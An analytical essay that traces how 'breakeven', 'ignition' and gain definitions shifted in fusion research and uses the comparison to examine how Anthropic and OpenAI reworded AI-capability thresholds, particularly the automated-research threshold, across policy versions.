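A boundary can also be drawn in time. In October 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a ring-shaped magnetic machine in Oxfordshire, reached 16.1 MW of fusion power while its heaters supplied about 25.4 MW. Keilhacker (1999) published two gains for this pulse, 0.62 and 0.95 ± 0.17, in *JET Deuterium-Tritium Results and their Implications*.

The lower figure is simply fusion power divided by heating power. The higher one allows for the fact that the plasma was still heating up. Some of the heaters' power was replacing the heat that the plasma lost, and some was adding to the energy stored in it. In a steady plasma the stored energy would no longer rise, so the heaters would need less power. At any moment, the power balance is roughly:

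Heating power + self-heating from fusion = losses + rise in stored energy

Subtracting the rise in stored energy from the heating power gives the same result as subtracting the self-heating from the losses. Keilhacker divided the fusion power by the losses minus the self-heating and got 0.95. This implies an effective input of about 17 MW, a third less than the heaters supplied.

Both calculations are correct, but they describe different things. A gain of 0.62 is what JET gave back at that moment for the power going in, and 0.95 is an estimate of what it would have given back if the plasma had stayed in the same state. Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues reported in *High fusion performance from deuterium-tritium plasmas in JET* that the higher value lasted for about half an energy confinement time (roughly the time the plasma takes to lose its heat) before instabilities ended the pulse.

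In *High DT Fusion Performance in ELM-Free H-Modes in JET*, Rimini, Andrew and colleagues reported gains of above 0.6 and around 0.9 for the same pulse. They noted that instabilities had ended all the pulses of this kind, so it was impossible to tell how the two gains would have compared as the plasma approached a steady state. This seriously limits what can be concluded from the higher figure. Its margin of error is also wide, from 0.78 to 1.12, so it doesn't settle whether the imagined steady plasma would reach breakeven. The lower figure clearly places the real plasma below breakeven.

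The choice affects what readers remember. The abstract of Keilhacker and colleagues' journal article gives only the higher figure, 0.95, though it calls the value "transient". Physics World's *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability* gives JET's gain as 0.67. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, lists it as 0.63. The small differences among the lower figures probably come from rounding or slightly different values for the heating power, but the gap between them and 0.95 comes from the definition.

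Wurzel and Hsu had to choose one convention to compare machines. JET's team subtracted the rise in stored energy, but the team at TFTR, an American rival, did not. Wurzel and Hsu followed TFTR in their original review because breakeven then corresponds to a gain of one for every magnetic machine. With the subtraction, the gain at breakeven depends on how fast the plasma is still heating up. The same reasoning would apply to any threshold meant to cover several organisations, where the best convention may be the one that gives a number the same meaning for all of them.

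Gain also depends on how long the measurement lasts. In a steadier pulse from the same 1997 campaign, JET's gain was 0.18 over 3.5 seconds. For two JET pulses from 2021, Wurzel and Hsu averaged the power over five seconds and two seconds, but for NIF they used the energy of the whole shot, which is over in billionths of a second. One JET pulse in 2023 released 69 MJ, eight times the most NIF has released, but its gain was only 0.37, so the machine with the record for fusion energy is not the one with the record for gain.

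### What each boundary is good for

Fuel gain is the best measure of how well compressed fuel burns, because it leaves out energy lost on the way to the fuel. Scientific gain is better for deciding whether a fusion concept still faces big physics problems. It includes losses such as laser light that the plasma reflects and particle beams that pass straight through, which is why Wurzel and Hsu recommend it. They prefer wall-plug gain for judging how close today's experiments are to a useful machine, since none of them generates electricity yet. Only engineering gain can be used to determine whether a plant would have electricity left to sell.

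The same scientific gain can also be enough for one type of fusion plant and too low for another. Wurzel and Hsu expect at least half of the electricity to reach the plasma in a magnetic plant, but only about a tenth to reach the target in a laser plant. They conclude that a magnetic plant needs a scientific gain of about 20, and a laser plant about 100.

A machine can produce surplus electricity without reaching scientific breakeven. Suppose it converts 90% of its input electricity into heating and recovers 95% of all the energy that comes out as electricity. With a scientific gain of 0.5, 100 units of electricity become 90 units of heating, and fusion adds 45. Recovering 95% of these 135 units gives about 128 units of electricity, a surplus of 28. An ordinary steam turbine could not recover nearly that much, and Wurzel and Hsu present the case as theoretical. Still, it shows that a machine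 doesn't have to pass these milestones in the order people usually list them.

### Why a plant needs an engineering gain of about ten

At an engineering gain of one, a plant uses all its electricity to run itself. At two it can sell half, at five 80%, at ten 90% and at twenty 95%. The share it can sell is 1 − 1/Q, where Q is the engineering gain, so each further increase in Q adds less. The owner must pay for turbines and generators large enough for all the electricity, including the part that goes back to the laser. The National Research Council wrote that a viable plant typically needs a gain of at least ten. Ten is not a sharp cutoff, but by then the plant uses only a tenth of its electricity to run itself.

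This requires a target gain of about 150 for a laser with 15% efficiency and about 320 for one with 7%. NIF's own laser would need more than 3,000. The Breakthrough Institute suggests that a practical plant like NIF would need a target gain of only 20 to 80. They disagree partly because the institute expects conversion to electricity to lose 20% to 40% of the energy, while the Council expects a loss of about 60%. The institute also gives no engineering gain that its plant should reach, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining difference is a dispute about fusion and how much comes from different meanings of "practical".

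Wurzel and Hsu also give ten as a rule of thumb, but as the minimum for wall-plug gain, which is scientific gain times driver efficiency. After 40% conversion to electricity, a wall-plug gain of ten leaves an engineering gain of about four by the Council's definition. A plant that just met their rule would use a quarter of its electricity to run itself, compared with a tenth for one that just met the Council's. If someone reported only that "experts say fusion needs a gain of ten", readers' interpretations of the requirement could differ by a factor of 2.5, even if they knew that it didn't refer to the target.

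A plant with a high engineering gain may still not be worth building. The Council considered a target that releases 200 MJ, which would yield about 80 MJ of electricity, worth about a dollar at the time. Each target would therefore have to cost much less than a dollar, and a large plant would have to ignite about 12 of them every second. NIF can fire at most a few such shots a day. At the same electricity price, the output of the December 2022 shot would have been worth less than two cents if a turbine had converted its heat to electricity.

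### What "economic Q" adds

Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, proposed a ratio that measures money instead of energy. Their economic Q is a plant's income from selling energy divided by its costs:

Economic Q = income ÷ (targets + replacement of worn parts + fixed costs)

Fixed costs cover construction, finance and regular running costs. A plant whose economic Q is below one loses money, however well its plasma performs.

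To compare plants of any size or type, Whyte and colleagues measure everything per square metre of the surface through which the fusion energy leaves. The energy damages this surface, so after a certain amount has passed through each square metre, the operator must shut the plant down and replace the surface. The model has ten inputs, including the price of energy, the lifetime of the surface, the time needed to replace it, the cost of the plant and the interest rate. Scientific gain enters only indirectly, through the plant's net efficiency, because a plant with a low gain has to feed more of its electricity back into the plant.

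Whyte and colleagues illustrate the model with a plant that sells energy at $100 per megawatt-hour and turns 40% of its fusion energy into electricity it can sell. The plant costs $10 million per square metre and runs for 30 years at a real interest rate of 2%. Replacing the surface takes about five weeks and costs $300,000 per square metre. They assume that targets are free. They stress that these inputs are a starting point and not a forecast.

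This plant breaks even at about 1.9 MW of fusion power per square metre. By the paper's formulas, each square metre then earns about $615,000 a year, which covers about $170,000 for new surfaces and $445,000 for fixed costs. Nearly doubling the power to 3.7 MW per square metre raises economic Q only to 1.5, because the surface wears out sooner and the plant spends more time shut down. Economic Q never gets much above three, however high the power.

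The model also relates engineering gain to economic Q. Suppose the example plant has an engineering gain of ten and just breaks even, with an economic Q of 1. If its engineering gain fell to two and nothing else changed, it would have much less electricity to sell, and its economic Q would drop to about 0.55. Raising the engineering gain to 20 would lift economic Q only to about 1.06. These diminishing returns are a better argument for a target of roughly ten than convention is.

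Cheap targets may matter more than either. A target that releases 1,000 MJ would give the example plant about 111 kilowatt-hours to sell, worth $11. If the target costs $10 and the wear on the surface another $3, the plant loses $2 on every shot, even before construction costs. Firing more of these targets would produce more fusion power but increase the loss. No energy ratio includes these costs, so a $10 target and a 10-cent target can have the same gain.

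Economic Q still leaves out taxes, the cost of developing the technology and most of the burden of regulation, and Whyte and colleagues call a value above one "necessary, but insufficient" for a viable plant. It can also change when the plant doesn't. At a real interest rate of 5% instead of 2%, the plant that just broke even would have an economic Q of about 0.75. A wider boundary brings the measure closer to what an investor cares about, but also makes it depend on more outside events and on more assumptions, such as the cost of a plant that nobody has built, which are harder to agree on than the amount of laser light that hit a target.

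### The same gap in AI thresholds

Some AI thresholds are implicitly ratios. Anthropic's automated-research threshold depends on whether AI can dramatically speed up AI progress, so it compares one rate of progress with another. If a developer promised stronger safeguards once its models had doubled the pace of its research, it could measure that pace by code written, experiments finished or how much its models improved. It could report its best month, as JET's team reported its best moment, or an average over the year. It could leave out the hours staff spend checking the models' work, much as target gain leaves out the electricity used to power the laser. It could compare the result with the pace before anyone used AI or with last year's pace, when everyone was already using it.

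Honest assessors who made these choices differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same company in the same month. A ratio is therefore not a milestone until its boundary is stated, and doubling the pace of research would become one only when the developer had written its choices down. The developer could also publish the result at a neighbouring boundary, as anyone can do for NIF by putting 0.0105 beside 1.54. This would take little work and would show readers how much the result depends on the choice of boundary.

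A narrow measurement boundary can suit both fusion researchers, who hope to cross their threshold, and AI developers, who often hope to stay below theirs. Counting only the energy close to the fuel raises the calculated gain, while testing an AI model without tools, extra time or expert help usually lowers its score.

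## How breakeven and ignition changed meaning in fusion

People who argue about AI thresholds disagree about whether a definition gradually changes when the people who have to meet it choose its wording. Fusion is relevant to this question because researchers have used "breakeven" and "ignition" in print for half a century, and their laboratories have had a lot to gain from reaching either.

### Breakeven at Livermore

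In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which later built NIF, described how lasers could compress fusion fuel. They judged performance by dividing the fusion energy by the laser energy. *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, an unsigned note from 2013, traces this ratio, called target gain, through the literature. A 1974 review defined breakeven as the point where the two energies are equal. A figure in H. G. Ahlstrom's 1981 account of Livermore's experiments defined "scientific breakeven" as a target gain of one. Edward Moses, head of the NIF project, still used the term this way in May 2007, when he described the facility's goal as producing more energy than the laser pulse contained.

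### An outside definition of ignition

Ignition was harder to define precisely. The helium nuclei that fusion produces carry a fifth of the energy released, and they can heat the fuel around them. In physical terms, fuel ignites when this heating exceeds all the cooling, causing a runaway rise in temperature. In the 1990s researchers had no good way to tell from measurements when a laser target had reached that point.

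The US Department of Energy wanted an outside opinion before it built NIF. According to Fusion Program Notes' *ICF Academy Panel Report* (1997), it asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which a 16-person committee under Steven Koonin of the California Institute of Technology carried out over about a year. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), the committee acknowledged that researchers did not agree on what ignition meant and adopted "gain greater than unity" for its own purposes. A footnote in the National Academies' *Executive Summary* of the review specifies that the fusion energy must exceed the laser energy that strikes the whole target, including the metal can around the fuel capsule.

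The committee based this choice on Livermore's prediction that a small increase in laser energy would take the yield from almost nothing to a gain of about six, so it hardly mattered where in that range the threshold was set. The committee also recorded two physical milestones at lower gains. At a gain of about 0.1, fusion heating would double the temperature at the centre, and at about 0.3 the burn would spread into the colder fuel around the centre.

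The exact threshold began to matter in August 2021, when a NIF shot reached a gain between 0.3 and 1. The facility took another sixteen months to pass 1. By then, as the Livermore physicist Hurricane (2023) recalled in *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion*, the Department of Energy had adopted the committee's definition, so the laboratory had to meet one it had not written.

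The Academies did not always follow their 1997 review in defining ignition as "gain greater than unity." An appendix to the National Research Council's *Interim Report* (2012) on fusion energy gives the physical definition, in which heating of the central hot spot exceeds all its energy losses. The Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) returns to the 1997 definition and cites that review.

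### The fuel-gain announcements

Livermore had expected to reach ignition by 2012 but missed that date. In late September 2013, a NIF shot released about 14 kJ of fusion energy, 75% more than the previous record. Moses wrote in an internal memo on 29 September that this yield exceeded the energy put into the imploding fuel, and added, "This is called scientific break-even." *A muted milestone for the National Ignition Facility* (Kramer 2013) published the passage. Under the definition Moses had used in 2007, breakeven would have required about 1.8 MJ, nearly 130 times what the shot released.

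*Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy* objects to this. It quotes the memo's wording, compares it with four decades of earlier usage, and comments beside the 1981 reference, "This is therefore a Livermore definition!" It gives NIF's best gain at the time as 0.0078. Robert McCrory, who directed the laser fusion laboratory at the University of Rochester, also said the result fell short of the old goal of scientific breakeven, according to Laser Focus World's *Progress at NIF, but no 'breakthrough'* (2013).

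A federal shutdown kept Livermore's staff from explaining the result, and some reporters got it badly wrong. Physics Today's *Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (2013) collected examples, including the headline "Fusion reaction produces net energy". Clery's sceptical article, *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?* (2013), correctly put the gain at 0.0077 but wrongly described Moses's milestone as producing more energy than the X-rays the capsule absorbed. The capsule had absorbed about 150 kJ, and the shot produced about a tenth of that.

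The 150 kJ figure comes from the team's own paper. By February 2014, Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues had replaced "scientific break-even" with the more precise "fuel gain" in *Fuel gain exceeding unity in an inertially confined fusion implosion*. They warned that a fuel gain above one did not mean the implosion had released more energy than the capsule absorbed or the laser delivered, and they gave both energies. Hurricane also told Nature that the total gain was "only about 1%" (*Laser fusion experiment extracts net energy from fuel*). Readers could work out the old ratio from the 2014 paper, but not from the memo's two sentences.

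The result had scientific merit. The team had reshaped the laser pulse to keep the capsule more stable, and much of the extra yield came from the fuel heating itself, which ignition requires. Betti and McCrory (2013), in *The significance of the latest NIF results*, called the result a very important step, though not ignition. However, fuel gain is a weaker threshold than target gain, because NIF's staff can measure the laser energy but have to infer the energy that reaches the fuel from neutron counts, temperatures and images. For the September shot, three methods based on the data gave fuel gains from 1.04, barely above the threshold of 1, to 1.44.

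### Ignition with a target gain of 0.72

On 8 August 2021, NIF released 1.37 MJ of fusion energy from 1.92 MJ of laser light, eight times its previous best. Two weeks later, *A step closer to fusion ignition* (Himmelstein, 2021) placed the result "at the threshold of fusion ignition". A year after the shot, *Lawson criterion for ignition exceeded in an inertial fusion experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree et al., 2022) reported that the shot had ignited by nine formulations of the Lawson criterion. The target gain was still 0.72. The team had analysed the shot more thoroughly by then, but it could report ignition only because it used the physical definition instead of the 1997 one.

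The Lawson criterion has changed meaning too. In 1955, John Lawson looked for the conditions for a useful reactor, which he defined as one with an energy gain of two. Wurzel and Hsu note that physicists now usually use his name for the conditions for ignition, as they themselves did in their original review. They recommend specifying which criterion is meant. This change seems to have benefited nobody, so self-interest can't be the only reason definitions drift.

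The case for the physical definition is strong. The definition was in print long before the shot, including in the Council's 2012 report. A gain of 0.72 was also well past both physical milestones that the 1997 committee had marked on the cliff. Modest changes to the target and the laser pulse had raised the yield eightfold, as expected for fuel near ignition. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues argue that a target gain of one has nothing to do with the physics of self-heating, and that people had conflated the two partly because good methods for judging self-heating did not yet exist.

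The paper acknowledges that some of its nine criteria can't separate ignition from a "burning plasma", in which fusion supplies more heat than the outside source but possibly less than the plasma loses. Two shots from earlier in 2021, with target gains below 0.1, also passed one of the criteria with 100% likelihood. The other eight separated the August shot from those two almost without overlap. The team's attempts to repeat the August shot had reached only a third to a half of its yield, so NIF was not yet igniting targets reliably.

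This redefinition is easy to check because the team also tested the shot against the old definition. Their table of ignition criteria lists the 1997 definition with "No" beside it. In the abstract, they also acknowledge that NIF had not yet achieved "scientific breakeven", meaning a target gain of one. The laboratory had thus returned to its earlier definition of breakeven, under which Moses's 2013 announcement was wrong. Wurzel and Hsu, writing independently, credit the August shot with igniting the hot spot and starting a spreading burn, but not with ignition as the Academies define it.

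The table shows how three NIF shots fare under each meaning.

| Shot | Fuel gain | Does fusion heating outrun the losses? | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.2 to 1.4 | No | 0.008 |
| August 2021 | About 76 | Yes | 0.72 |
| December 2022 | About 160 | Yes | 1.5 |

Wurzel and Hsu also had to change a definition, and they did it openly. Their 2025 update uses the burn time that experimenters measure, which they had previously divided by three. This moved both the ignition line and most of the laser results up by a factor of three on their charts. Someone who compared only the data points in the two versions might have concluded that NIF had tripled its performance. The update opens with a list of seven changes to the charts, including this one.

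### December 2022 and "net energy"

The shot of 5 December 2022 settled the argument about ignition because, according to *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023), it "now meets all definitions". *Achievement of target gain larger than unity in an inertial fusion experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and colleagues) described the shot as the first laboratory result to exceed "scientific breakeven", again in the 1981 sense.

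The dispute then moved to the phrase "net energy gain". WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion ‘net energy gain’ is more hype than breakthrough* reported the objections of Steven Krivit, a science journalist. It criticized the laboratory's press release and events for leaving out details that undercut the claims about future power, mainly the electricity used to run the laser. Livermore's scientists shared this figure with other physicists. Hurricane's physics colloquium slides from March 2023 include it and state that a target gain above one is not "net energy gain", but few members of the public read such slides. The WHYY article also mislabels a boundary by describing all the laser energy as going directly into the fuel, which received only about 1% of it.

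### JT-60's equivalent gain

Magnetic fusion also has a disputed claim of breakeven. In 1998 the team running JT-60U, a ring-shaped machine in Japan, reported an "equivalent" gain of 1.25. The machine ran on deuterium alone, so the team used the plasma's measured temperature, density and heat losses to calculate how much fusion power it would have produced if half the deuterium had been tritium.

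Deuterium reacts far less readily with itself than with tritium, and each deuterium-deuterium reaction releases less energy. At JT-60U's temperatures, a deuterium plasma yields roughly 1/200 of the fusion power that an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium would. JT-60U's actual gain was therefore probably below 0.01.

The calculation is still reasonable, because physicists need some way to compare their plasmas and most machines never use tritium, which is radioactive, scarce and awkward to handle. Wurzel and Hsu also use equivalent values for such comparisons in their charts of plasma conditions. But an equivalent gain is a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run. Adding tritium can change how well a plasma holds its heat, and JT-60U closed in 2008 without anyone testing the prediction.

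The Japanese team didn't conceal this, since "equivalent" was part of the name. But if someone repeats the number without that word, 1.25 looks like a breakeven 24 years before NIF's. When Wurzel and Hsu added a chart of scientific gain in 2025, they counted only fusion energy that an experiment had actually released. On that basis, they give the record for this type of machine to JET's 1997 pulse, whose gain was well below one.

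### ITER's tenfold gain

ITER is an international experimental reactor under construction in southern France. Its designers want 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of ten. In 2017 Krivit began reporting that the project's public materials presented this as a gain for the whole plant. Some called the 50 MW "input power", which a reader could easily take to mean all the power the reactor consumes. Krivit put the electricity needed to run the reactor at about 300 MW.

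With that figure, the plant would release about 1.7 times as much fusion energy as the electricity it used. If it had a turbine that converted 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, it would generate 200 MW, which is 100 MW less than it used.

After Krivit's reports, ITER revised its website to specify that the 50 MW is heating power delivered to the plasma. The project says that its technical goal had always been a power ratio for the plasma, and that ITER is an experiment with no equipment for generating electricity. It also publishes the site's expected electricity demand, which ranges from about 110 MW to brief peaks of 620 MW. These points are a good defence of the goal but not of the earlier publicity, because the politicians and taxpayers who fund ITER could misread "input power" even if specialists were unlikely to.

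In this case the definition stayed the same, but the people who explained it to the public left out the boundary, which made the number sound more impressive. Krivit could show this because the technical documents still gave the full definition. Even specialists can be slightly imprecise about the boundary. Wurzel and Hsu state ITER's goal as a *fuel* gain of ten, but if the plasma absorbs 90% of the heating, as they assume elsewhere, a fuel gain of ten would be a scientific gain of nine.

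### What private companies mean by net energy

Private fusion companies use "net energy" and similar phrases for at least four different things. Commonwealth Fusion Systems calls its SPARC machine a net-energy device, meaning that the plasma should release more fusion power than it receives as heating. Wurzel and Hsu give SPARC's stated goal as a gain of two. If half the heaters' electricity reached the plasma and a turbine converted 40% of the fusion energy to electricity, a machine with that gain would return about 40% of the electricity its heaters used.

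Helion, in Washington state, aims for "net electricity", which compares the electricity produced with the electricity used. Pacific Fusion, a Californian company, promises "net facility gain", or more fusion energy than its machine stores before a shot. That is stricter than target gain but leaves out the conversion to electricity. Canada's General Fusion is working towards "scientific breakeven equivalent" in a plasma without tritium, much as JT-60U's team did.

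Most of these companies explain their term somewhere, and Pacific Fusion and General Fusion include part of the boundary in the name. An investor who read only the headlines could still think all four were aiming for the same threshold. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a particular design sometimes overestimate its performance, especially in unpublished material. One mistake is to use the pulse length where the calculation needs the time the plasma holds its heat.

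Single-number scores, such as the commonly used "triple product" of density, temperature and confinement time, can also mislead. In Wurzel and Hsu's update, one deuterium shot on a machine called MagLIF falls on the line for a gain of one. But that line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV (kiloelectronvolts), and the shot reached only 2.6 keV, so it was far from breakeven.

### Telling better physics from flattery

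Livermore announced milestones in both the 2013 memo and the 2022 ignition paper while its target gain was below one. In the memo, Moses applied a term that already had a definition to an easier achievement. The 2022 team used a word whose meaning physicists had long disputed, but they applied a criterion that was in print before the shot and reported that the shot failed the official definition. An outsider could tell the two cases apart without knowing anyone's motives.

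Self-interest probably influences definitions. The loose uses of "scientific break-even" and "input power" both made the organisation concerned look better, and the record contains no similar slip that made a laboratory look worse. But laboratories also corrected themselves, Livermore within five months and ITER after public criticism. Fusion therefore only partly supports the view that outsiders must control the definition. The 1997 committee's wording worked well partly because Livermore couldn't amend it. But the 1981 definition of breakeven came from a paper about Livermore's own work, and critics used it just as effectively in 2013 because nobody could edit a journal article after publication. Keeping the old text available may matter as much as who wrote it.

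An old definition is useful only if people can still apply it. Critics could recalculate NIF's gain in 2013 because they knew the laser energy as well as the fusion yield. If Livermore had published the energy that reached the fuel but not the laser energy, readers could have seen from the 1981 definition that the word had changed meaning, but not that the shot fell short of the original threshold by a factor of more than a hundred. Similarly, an AI developer that replaces a test would have to keep reporting results on the old test for a while, even if it kept every earlier version of its policy online.

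## How AI companies have rewritten their thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023 and lists the old ones on its website, so readers can trace how a threshold changed, as critics did with "breakeven" in Livermore's papers. The automated-research threshold is the most useful one to trace because Anthropic worded it five ways between October 2024 and July 2026. Part of the definition is numerical, so readers can work out which developments would have met one wording but not the next.

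### Five wordings in 21 months

When Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, it feared that AI able to speed up AI development would bring sudden advances that it could not assess in time. It also thought this ability might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

A model could meet the original threshold either by doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds to clarify which abilities would need more than its level 3 safeguards. The first required level 3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. The second required at least level 4 security, which should stop even states from stealing the weights.

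Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the arithmetic behind the speed-up. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. It multiplied three yearly figures: a 4.2-fold increase in the computing used for training, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after training. A model would meet the threshold if one year brought as much growth as two years at that pace. That is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Squaring the yearly figure also magnifies any error in it. Anthropic called the 3-fold gain an informal estimate, and if the true figure were 2, the required growth would fall to about 550-fold.

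Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a single test. The company would treat the threshold as met once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic removed the 35-fold estimate, which had given readers a figure for the historical pace, and the reference to an entry-level researcher. In the changelog, it gave no separate reason for either omission and referred readers to its announcement of the whole rewrite.

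Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) brought back a test based on staff but set it much higher. Models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also meet it if Anthropic observed or expected twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation had to be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend had to be one that "could lead" to still faster progress. Anthropic made the edit because readers had found the February wording unclear.

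METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic speed-up, which is a good reason to have both tests. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress might be far faster even though people still chose the direction of the research.

The April wording left unclear whether the threshold would be met if AI merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, perhaps because chips were scarce. After someone asked about this case, Anthropic decided in July that it would not count, because a steady trend might well stay steady. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes AI progress faster and faster. It therefore added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had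 sustained without significant help from AI. It also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead". The July wording was still in force in December 2026.

| In force from | What would meet the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that does an entry-level researcher's whole job, or two ordinary years' growth in effective compute within one year | Average growth from 2018 to 2024 |
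| March 2025 | The same two tests, now separate thresholds with separate safeguards | The same |
| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years' progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same two tests | For the rate, both the April baseline and the fastest sustained rate observed without such help |

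### What divides the April and July wordings

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's growth rather than doubling it. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two such years of progress fit into one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). This example is only an illustration and leaves out improvements made after training, so the drop from 1,225 to 81 doesn't mean that Anthropic made the threshold 15 times easier to meet.

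The calculation is simpler in triplings. A year of ninefold progress contains two triplings (3 × 3), and a year of 81-fold progress contains four. Suppose that ninefold a year is the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI. Suppose also that progress without AI would now be slower, at one and a half triplings a year (about 5.2-fold), and that with AI's help it is three triplings a year (27-fold).

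Three is twice one and a half, so the company meets the April rate test. But the July wording also requires four triplings, twice the old record, and the company is one short. The table adds two cases with the same ninefold record. The figures are invented, and every case assumes the threshold's other conditions hold.

| Progress without AI | Actual progress | April test of rate | July test of rate |
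|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (1 tripling) | 9-fold (2 triplings) | Met | Not met |
| 5.2-fold (1.5 triplings) | 27-fold (3 triplings) | Met | Not met |
| 9-fold (2 triplings) | 81-fold (4 triplings) | Met | Met |

Any case that meets the July test also meets the April one, because the July test keeps the April comparison and adds another. The July edit therefore made this route harder, whatever Anthropic intended in April.

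Anthropic's stated reason applies only to the top row, where AI keeps an otherwise slowing field at its old pace. In the middle row, progress is 50% faster than it has ever been without AI, and the July wording excludes that case too. In Anthropic's defence, the middle row would probably have failed the February test, since that test also compared progress with the past. On this reading, the April wording was the exception, and in July the company partly restored what it had meant all along.

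Outsiders can also check the historical baseline more easily than the hypothetical one. Anyone can estimate how fast AI progressed from 2018 to 2024, and the answer won't change much. How fast it would have progressed in 2026 without AI's help can't be observed, so it has to be calculated, much like JT-60U's equivalent gain, and only Anthropic has most of the data needed to do that.

The comparison added in July depends on which periods Anthropic counts as free of significant help from AI, though it looks more solid because it uses an observed rate. Suppose the company once sustained two and a half triplings a year, or about 15.6-fold growth. If it attributes that growth to hiring and more chips, the period sets the record and the threshold rises to five triplings, or 243-fold. If it attributes the growth to AI, the record stays at ninefold and the threshold at 81-fold.

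According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August 2026 that causes other than AI had produced its 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. A record has to last for at least three model generations, so the 2025 speed-up may not qualify. If it does, Anthropic's view that AI didn't cause it would raise the threshold without any edit to the text.

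### What the notices left out

On its website, Anthropic described the April edit as one of two "minor" updates. It explained that the February wording could refer either to progress in AI's overall abilities or to researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic had meant progress. The distinction matters because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. But Anthropic did not mention in the notice that it had also changed the baseline from the historical record to an estimate of progress without AI, or that it had added the test of replacing its staff.

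Both this notice and the changelog, where Anthropic admits to "some substantive changes", are defensible if the company was judging the edit by its own intentions. But a reader deciding whether to open the redline would draw a different conclusion from each.

The March 2025 notice has a similar gap. Anthropic announced on its website that it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It didn't mention there that this replaced an older promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It disclosed the replacement in the changelog. Its reason, which may be right, was that thresholds don't naturally fall into levels.

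Anthropic has also loosened its rule on giving notice of changes. In May 2025 it promised to update the public policy before any change took effect, but by July 2026 the promise was to update it on or before the day of the change. The difference may be only a few hours, but outsiders can no longer count on a chance to object before a new threshold applies.

### Anthropic's other edits

Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold originally triggered stronger safeguards. When Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint, it explained that it had set the original level before it understood the threats well. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to be close to level 3 security and promised to publish an update and start testing for the full automated-research thresholds. In February 2026, 16 months after the change, the checkpoint was missing from the list of thresholds, and the ability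 no longer triggered anything of its own.

In May 2025, Anthropic weakened a safeguard without changing its thresholds. Its level 3 security standard had exempted the company from guarding against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. The company therefore no longer had to guard against a skilled employee acting alone.

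Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak would allow more easily than a theft. It also argued that very few employees could steal a model. Both points are reasonable, but the edit removed part of the requirement on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated the level 3 standard and had to meet it. Anthropic called the edit a "minor revision" to a footnote on its website.

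In May 2026, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons became easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Until then, a model met it by significantly helping a capable team make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The old wording might have covered a model that speeds up every stage of the work for a team that already has such a specialist, but the new wording probably doesn't.

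Mowshowitz considers this kind of substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. The new wording is clearly better in one respect, because it compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, whereas the old wording had no baseline.

Some edits narrowed a threshold by leaving words out. Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, but since February 2026 they have covered only chemical and biological weapons.

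### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its first framework, from December 2023. The 2023 version sorted dangers into four levels from Low to Critical, and the 2025 version kept only High and Critical. Some abilities also changed level. In 2023, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel biological threat. The 2025 version listed this ability only under Critical, and only for highly dangerous threats, which removed one way to reach High. But the 2025 version also compared models with a fixed baseline of 2021 tools, which made High easier to reach.

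OpenAI also turned its threshold for autonomy into one for AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if its help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is for a new generation of models to take a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. By Anthropic's arithmetic, progress at five times the rate would turn ninefold growth into 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, which is far above Anthropic's threshold of 81-fold. But OpenAI's baseline is a fixed year, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI.

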